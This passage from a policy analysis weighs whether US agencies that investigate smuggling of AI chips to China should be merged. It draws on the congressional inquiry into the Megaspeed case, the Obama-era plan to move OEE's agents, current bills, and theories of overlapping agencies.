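Several groups in Congress are examining what happened. Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Jensen Huang testified behind closed doors to two House committees at the start of December and appeared at a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December.

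Lutnick is due before the same Senate committee on 17 December. *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a sworn, transcribed interview, while Lotz and Pantazi reported that he had agreed to testify in public.

Senators could ask him when an agency first proposed listing Megaspeed, when Commerce circulated the proposal, and who closed the 50 or 60 cases. Those facts would settle much of the dispute. According to Lotz and Pantazi, a highly classified memo warning of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang reached Lutnick, and senators may ask about that too. Documents may be more useful than his recollections, though the department's inspector general found in June that BIS's records have gaps.

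Lutnick had already broken one commitment to testify. At the 3 December hearing, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, pressed the committee to make sure he appeared on the new date. The committee authorised a subpoena by voice vote with no audible opposition. If Lutnick fails to appear, the chairman, Tim Scott, can issue it without another vote.

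## Would one enforcement agency do better?

If Commerce officials did hold back chip cases in 2025, one remedy would be to move the criminal investigators out of the department. The Obama administration once planned to do this because it thought the agencies were interfering with each other's work.

### The plan to move OEE's agents to Homeland Security

The export control reform that began in 2010 had three phases. In the first two, officials rewrote rules and control lists under powers they already had. The third needed new laws, and the administration intended to ask Congress to move OEE's criminal investigators into a single export enforcement unit inside ICE, HSI's parent agency. The officials who handled civil violations at Commerce and State would have joined a new agency that issued all export licences. The FBI would have kept its powers, so the number of main investigating agencies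 would have fallen from three to two.

*Defending the "Higher Walls"* (Bartlett and Poling, 2015), a law journal article, examines the plan and draws on interviews with officials on both sides. Both authors are export lawyers, and Poling used to prosecute export cases at the Justice Department. The article quotes a fact sheet in which the administration complained of "blue on blue" incidents, where one agency's actions harmed another's investigation. Supporters of the merger also pointed to HSI's power to search at the border, its offices abroad and its long relationship with CBP. OEE was weaker then than it is now. It could not set up front companies for undercover work or apply for wiretaps, and its agents needed Homeland Security's cooperation to investigate abroad.

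BIS did not favour the plan, according to current and former officials, including Mark Menefee, a former OEE director. They valued having agents who worked only on export controls, and warned that HSI could reassign its agents to immigration or child pornography cases. Menefee gave his interview in January 2015, ten years before an order by President Trump made immigration HSI's primary mission. If the merger had gone ahead, the order would probably have applied to OEE's former agents too.

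OEE officials had already raised another objection with GAO in 2012. Criminal and civil cases often arise from the same facts, and the officials feared that the government would pursue fewer civil penalties if the investigators worked in a different department.

Several federal prosecutors told Bartlett and Poling that competition between agencies led to arrests that nobody would otherwise have made. One senior prosecutor said that if HSI did not want to look at some records, prosecutors could ask the FBI instead. The example is a poor argument against this plan, because the FBI would still have been available under it. It does suggest why some prosecutors had come to like overlapping powers. In contrast, most of the prosecutors GAO interviewed for its 1993 audit had wanted to give the criminal cases to Customs.

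The administration also undercut its own proposal. It was moving less sensitive military items from the State Department's control list to Commerce's. When critics called this deregulation, it replied that Commerce had over 100 special agents dedicated to export controls, the same agents it planned to remove from Commerce. In July 2010 President Obama had also signed a law that made OEE's police powers permanent. Until then, its agents had relied on the US Marshals Service to deputise them whenever the old export act lapsed.

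Opponents compared the plan with proposals to merge the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) into the FBI, which the Reagan administration considered in 1982 and 1985 and the Clinton administration in 1993. Supporters of that merger wanted to save on administration, end disputes over who should lead, and let the FBI's director move agents between drug cases and other work. Critics of the merger feared that drug enforcement would become one of many programmes competing for money inside the FBI. Charles Schumer, then a member of the House, argued that well-managed rivalry could produce more investigations and convictions.

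Bartlett and Poling accepted that the comparison was imperfect. The DEA was much larger than BIS, and both the DEA and the FBI already answered to the Attorney General. The DEA also had close relationships with foreign governments that a merger might have damaged. In export enforcement, HSI had a larger network abroad than BIS, so foreign relationships were a reason to merge.

The two lawyers concluded that Congress should leave OEE where it was, because the government would lose expertise in a merger. If Congress created a single licensing agency, they wanted it to have its own criminal investigators. They based their view that the existing system worked well on interviews, some anonymous, and on examples of successful joint cases. Like GAO, they could not count the shipments that every agency had missed.

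The plan failed mainly because it depended on Congress. Several committees had a stake in export controls, and Bartlett and Poling thought legislation unlikely. When their article appeared in December 2015, the White House had issued no directions on how to carry out the merger, and Congress had not debated it. Obama had meanwhile created E2C2 by executive order, where the agencies could settle disputes without a merger. In 2018 Congress gave Commerce undercover and wiretap powers under ECRA, which removed much of the practical reason to move its agents.

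### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, revived the idea of a merger in November 2025. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) called for a "consolidated economic statecraft entity" that would include at least BIS, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, and a State Department office for export control cooperation. The commission argued that too many agencies shared the work, according to MLex's *US commission recommends new export control regime to crack down on China* (2025).

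Unlike Obama's plan, this would move OEE's agents together with the licensing officials they work with. But HSI and the FBI would keep their export cases, so three sets of investigators would still need to check whether they were pursuing the same people.

In May 2026 Representative Ronny Jackson introduced the *Strategic Export Controls and Border Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would authorise a new export controls office in the State Department, adding to the several that already handle export controls. It went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

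Most other proposals in Congress would strengthen BIS or give other departments more influence over it. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several such bills and sent them to the full House. The table lists those most relevant to enforcement, with the votes recorded in the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

| Bill | Sponsor | Purpose | Committee vote |
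|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8169 | Wagner | Faster decisions on the Entity List | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8036 | Baird | Let State, Defense or Energy propose export rules to a cabinet-level board | 25–19 |
| H.R. 4505 | Kamlager-Dove | More export control officers abroad | 41–3 |
| H.R. 7003 | Shreve | Let BIS appoint highly qualified experts | 42–2 |
| H.R. 4920 | Crow | Modernise BIS's computer systems | 39–5 |
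| H.R. 5853 | Self | Higher civil penalties | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8202 | Mackenzie | Ten years to bring a case | 44–0 |
| H.R. 6322 | Kean | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | 43–1 |

Ann Wagner's bill is most directly relevant to the delay over Megaspeed. As introduced, it would let other agencies propose changes to the Entity List without going through BIS and would require the End-User Review Committee to vote on them, according to *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (Inside Trade, 2026). Member agencies can already make proposals, but Commerce controls when the committee considers them. On 18 June Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill with the same title, the *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee.

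The whistleblower bill could do more than any reorganisation to uncover chip smuggling inside the United States. A reward might persuade more people to come forward, as insiders did in Operation Gatekeeper, regardless of which agency takes the tips.

Jason Crow's bill addresses the kind of weakness the inspector general found in BIS's case system. In June he offered a version of it as an amendment to a larger bill. The amendment would authorise $25 million a year for BIS's systems through fiscal year 2029 (House Rules Committee, 2026).

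### The theory of overlapping agencies

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the common belief that overlapping agencies are simply wasteful. He began with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the pilot used other parts of the aircraft to make up for a damaged rudder. Engineers include backup parts so that a machine can be more reliable than any one of its components. Landau thought overlapping agencies could make government more reliable in the same way, provided that one agency's failure did not cause the others to fail.

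The benefit of having three agencies depends on whether they detect shipments independently. Suppose that OEE, HSI and the FBI each catch 10% of illegal chip shipments, a figure chosen only for illustration because nobody knows the real share for any agency. If each agency's chance of catching a shipment doesn't depend on whether the others catch it, the chance that a shipment escapes all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so together they catch 27.1%. If all three rely on the same signals, they catch and miss the same shipments, and the total stays at 10%.

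Landau's argument also assumes that each agency's effort is fixed. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) presents a mathematical model in which agencies choose how hard to work. An agency that wants smuggling stopped may do less if it expects another agency to do the job. If each of the three reduces its effort and catches only 3% of shipments, together they catch 8.7%, less than one agency that catches 10%.

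| Illustrative assumption | Shipments caught |
|---|---|
| One agency catches 10% | 10% |
| Three agencies catch 10% each, independently | 27.1% |
| Three agencies catch 10% each, from the same signals | 10% |
| Three agencies slacken to 5% each, independently | 14.3% |
| Three agencies slacken to 3% each, independently | 8.7% |

The three agencies together would do no better than one only if each cut its detection rate by about two-thirds, to roughly 3.5%, which is a large drop. GAO also found in 1993 that the agencies were rivals, which is the opposite of leaving the work to each other. But an HSI manager with many other crimes to investigate might still be happy to leave a slow chip case to OEE.

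Comparing the present system with a single agency that catches 10% also overstates the advantage of separate agencies, because a merged agency would inherit all their staff. If detection rose in proportion to staff, the merged agency would catch 30%, slightly more than three independent agencies would, because its agents would not find the same shipment twice. The case for separate agencies therefore depends on their noticing different things or making different decisions.

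In the independent example, an agency that found a shipment would learn 19% of the time that at least one of the others had found it too. The reported figure for actual cases is much higher. In July 2014 Denis McDonough, the White House chief of staff, said that another department was already working on the lead or had useful information in 57% of new cases that went through E2C2. A year earlier an FBI official had expressed surprise at a 60% match between the centre's checks and information on an FBI target. Bartlett and Poling quote both figures, and ICE's later totals don't include a newer version of either.

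A match could be just an old file on a freight forwarder, and the figures cover all kinds of exports, but they suggest that the agencies often watch the same people. Having three of them therefore probably helps much less than the independent example implies. The chip cases are some evidence against this, because a tip from a company and the FBI's intelligence are different signals. However, a false export declaration can mislead all the agencies at once.

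### Acting alone or by agreement

Overlap also affects what happens after somebody finds a suspicious shipment. Suppose, again as an illustration, that two offices decide independently and each would pursue a sound case 80% of the time. If either can act alone, the case goes ahead 96% of the time, because both turn it down only 4% of the time. If both must agree, it goes ahead only 64% of the time.

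OEE and HSI can each open a criminal investigation, so if one passes up a sound chip case, the other can still pursue it. But overlapping duties can also hinder enforcement. In 2006, Commerce needed Homeland Security's agreement before it could search or seize goods at a port.

Honest exporters are more likely to be investigated when either office can act alone. If each office would independently pursue an innocent company 10% of the time, the company faces an investigation 19% of the time when either may act, but only 1% of the time when both must agree. This matters most for detentions, because AI chips lose value while agents examine them. A sensible arrangement would let any agency hold a shipment briefly but require more agreement among agencies before the government could keep it for months.

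In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi treated overlapping powers as a normal result of how Congress makes laws. They thought merging agencies was often impractical and could create new problems, so they focused on ways to make agencies work together, mainly duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint decisions, and direction from the president.

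Export enforcement already uses all four tools. Congress required agencies to share information under ECRA, HSI and BIS signed a memorandum in 2024, several departments vote on the Entity List, and a president created E2C2. But E2C2 cannot penalise an agency that withholds a lead, and more tools of this kind will not help much unless someone has the power and the information to check that agencies use them.

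### Expertise and duplicated work

The best argument for leaving OEE in Commerce is that its agents know the rules. They spend thirteen weeks at a federal training centre and at least a year learning the regulations on the job, and they have licensing officers close at hand.

Arms exports show that investigators can enforce export controls without working in the licensing agency. The State Department licenses weapons but has no criminal investigators for these cases, so it refers suspected crimes to HSI or the FBI. In fiscal year 2012, investigations by Homeland Security's agents still led to 443 convictions under the arms export law. The comparison is less helpful for chips. State officials told GAO that firearms were fairly routine to classify, whereas whether a chip needs a licence can depend on its performance, its destination and the date of the shipment.

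A merged agency could also keep a group of specialists, though only for as long as its leaders wanted to. ICE did something like this in 2010. Some of its field managers had struggled to balance competing priorities, so it set up centres whose staff worked only on illegal exports.

Having armed investigators inside a licensing agency may discourage companies from admitting mistakes. Bartlett and Poling disagreed about this. One wanted compliance specialists to read voluntary disclosures first, as they do at the State Department, so that companies would not fear being treated as criminals. The other wanted investigators to read them from the start, because a company can make a serious violation look harmless. OEE's director told them that disclosures led to fewer than a tenth of its enforcement matters in 2014, so they were a minor source of cases. They may have become a smaller one since.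 Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry.

Duplicated work is a weaker reason to merge the agencies than it first appears. In the example where the three agencies detect shipments independently, they would find 271 of every 1,000 smuggled shipments, and more than one agency would find only 28 of them. McDonough's figure implies far more overlap in practice, but little work is wasted if two agencies learn early that they are pursuing the same case and then share it or one drops it. Much more is wasted when both continue without knowing about each other.

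A merger would put OEE's and HSI's case files in one system, which would make such overlaps easier to spot. In 2015 E2C2 still relied on liaison officers to search their own agencies' records. A shared search tool would provide much of the same benefit without moving any staff, if the agencies were willing to enter their cases.

### Compromised investigations

A single chain of command should reduce the risk of one agent ruining another's case. In 1988, when a Commerce agent telephoned a company that Customs was investigating, no supervisor had authority over both agencies' agents. In a merged agency, a supervisor could have told the agent to wait.

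Officials disagreed about how often such trouble still occurred. An unnamed White House official told Reuters there was great animosity over who was in charge. Douglas Hassebrock, then OEE's director, wrote to Poling that confusion between agencies had not been an issue in his time, and that good relationships between agents mattered more than the centre. Hassebrock had an interest in keeping his office independent, and the White House official may have heard mainly about the worst disputes.

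Merging agencies does not stop their offices from quarrelling. Bartlett and Poling describe a dispute in which the Chicago offices of Homeland Security and OEE opposed the Boston offices of Homeland Security, OEE and the FBI, so Homeland Security and OEE each had offices on both sides.

Moving OEE into HSI would also leave the most difficult boundary in place, the one between the FBI and the other agencies. The FBI sometimes wants to watch a smuggling network for longer to learn how it works, while other agencies want to make arrests. To remove that conflict, Congress would have to either give the FBI all export cases or take them away from it and lose much of the benefit of its intelligence work. Merging OEE and HSI would prevent some conflicts between investigations, but the agencies would still need E2C2 or something like it.

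### Money and agents

OEE is small, and its agents have more leads than they can easily follow. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that each agent had an average of 19 leads on top of open cases. If those leads are worth pursuing, finding more suspicious shipments would achieve little unless the bureau also had more people to investigate them. A merger with HSI would make a much larger pool of agents available for OEE's cases.

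Commerce would rather expand its own enforcement staff. For fiscal year 2027 it asked for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, costing nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. The request would roughly double BIS's enforcement unit. Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that fines would bring in far more than the agents cost. They might, but fines are a bad way to judge agents who are supposed to catch smugglers. Large fines usually come from established companies that can pay them, while a shell company that exports chips may have no money left when agents find it.

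A small agency's budget is also easy to disrupt. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency funding from BIS, 10.5% of its budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senate Democrats called the decision illegal. A larger agency could absorb such a loss more easily, but it could also move its export agents to other work without a vote in Congress, as happened when HSI shifted to immigration cases.

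For chip smuggling, extra agents at OEE would therefore be safer than the same number at HSI, provided that Commerce's leaders let them work.

### Political interference

That condition is the main reason to doubt that Commerce should have sole control. Commerce officials admitted to Bartlett and Poling that some people saw OEE's mission as contrary to the department's job of promoting exports. The allegations about stalled Nvidia cases describe what could happen if that tension went unchecked.

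Moving the agents to a different department would end that conflict, but they would still answer to someone with political priorities. HSI already has a different main task, and the FBI answers to an Attorney General whom the president can dismiss. It would therefore be risky to give any one department all the agents who can investigate exports.

In Ting's model, overlap between agencies is most useful to politicians when the agencies do not share the politicians' aims, and less useful when at least one agency does. Congress would have less need for HSI and the FBI as a check on Commerce if it could be sure that Commerce's leaders wanted every chip smuggler caught, but in late 2026 many members were not at all sure of that.

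Landau's argument makes clear that this protection is limited. The FBI can take up a case that Commerce blocks, but a president who wants to protect a company can put pressure on Commerce, Homeland Security and Justice at the same time, so three agencies would offer little more safety than one. Overlap also doesn't protect powers that only one agency holds, so Wagner's bill on the Entity List could matter more in a case like Megaspeed than moving OEE's agents.

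Supporters of a single agency reasonably reply that overlap lets officials blame other agencies, as Bessent blamed Commerce over Megaspeed. With one agency in charge, Congress would know whom to question.

Even if Congress knows which agency to question, it still needs answers. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about the enforcement of controls on AI chips to China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Whether or not Congress merges the agencies, it could require each one to report when it opened and closed each chip case and who decided to close it. Agencies could give the committees details of open investigations in secret. These reports would make it harder for a department to drop a case quietly and would show how often another agency picked up a dropped case.
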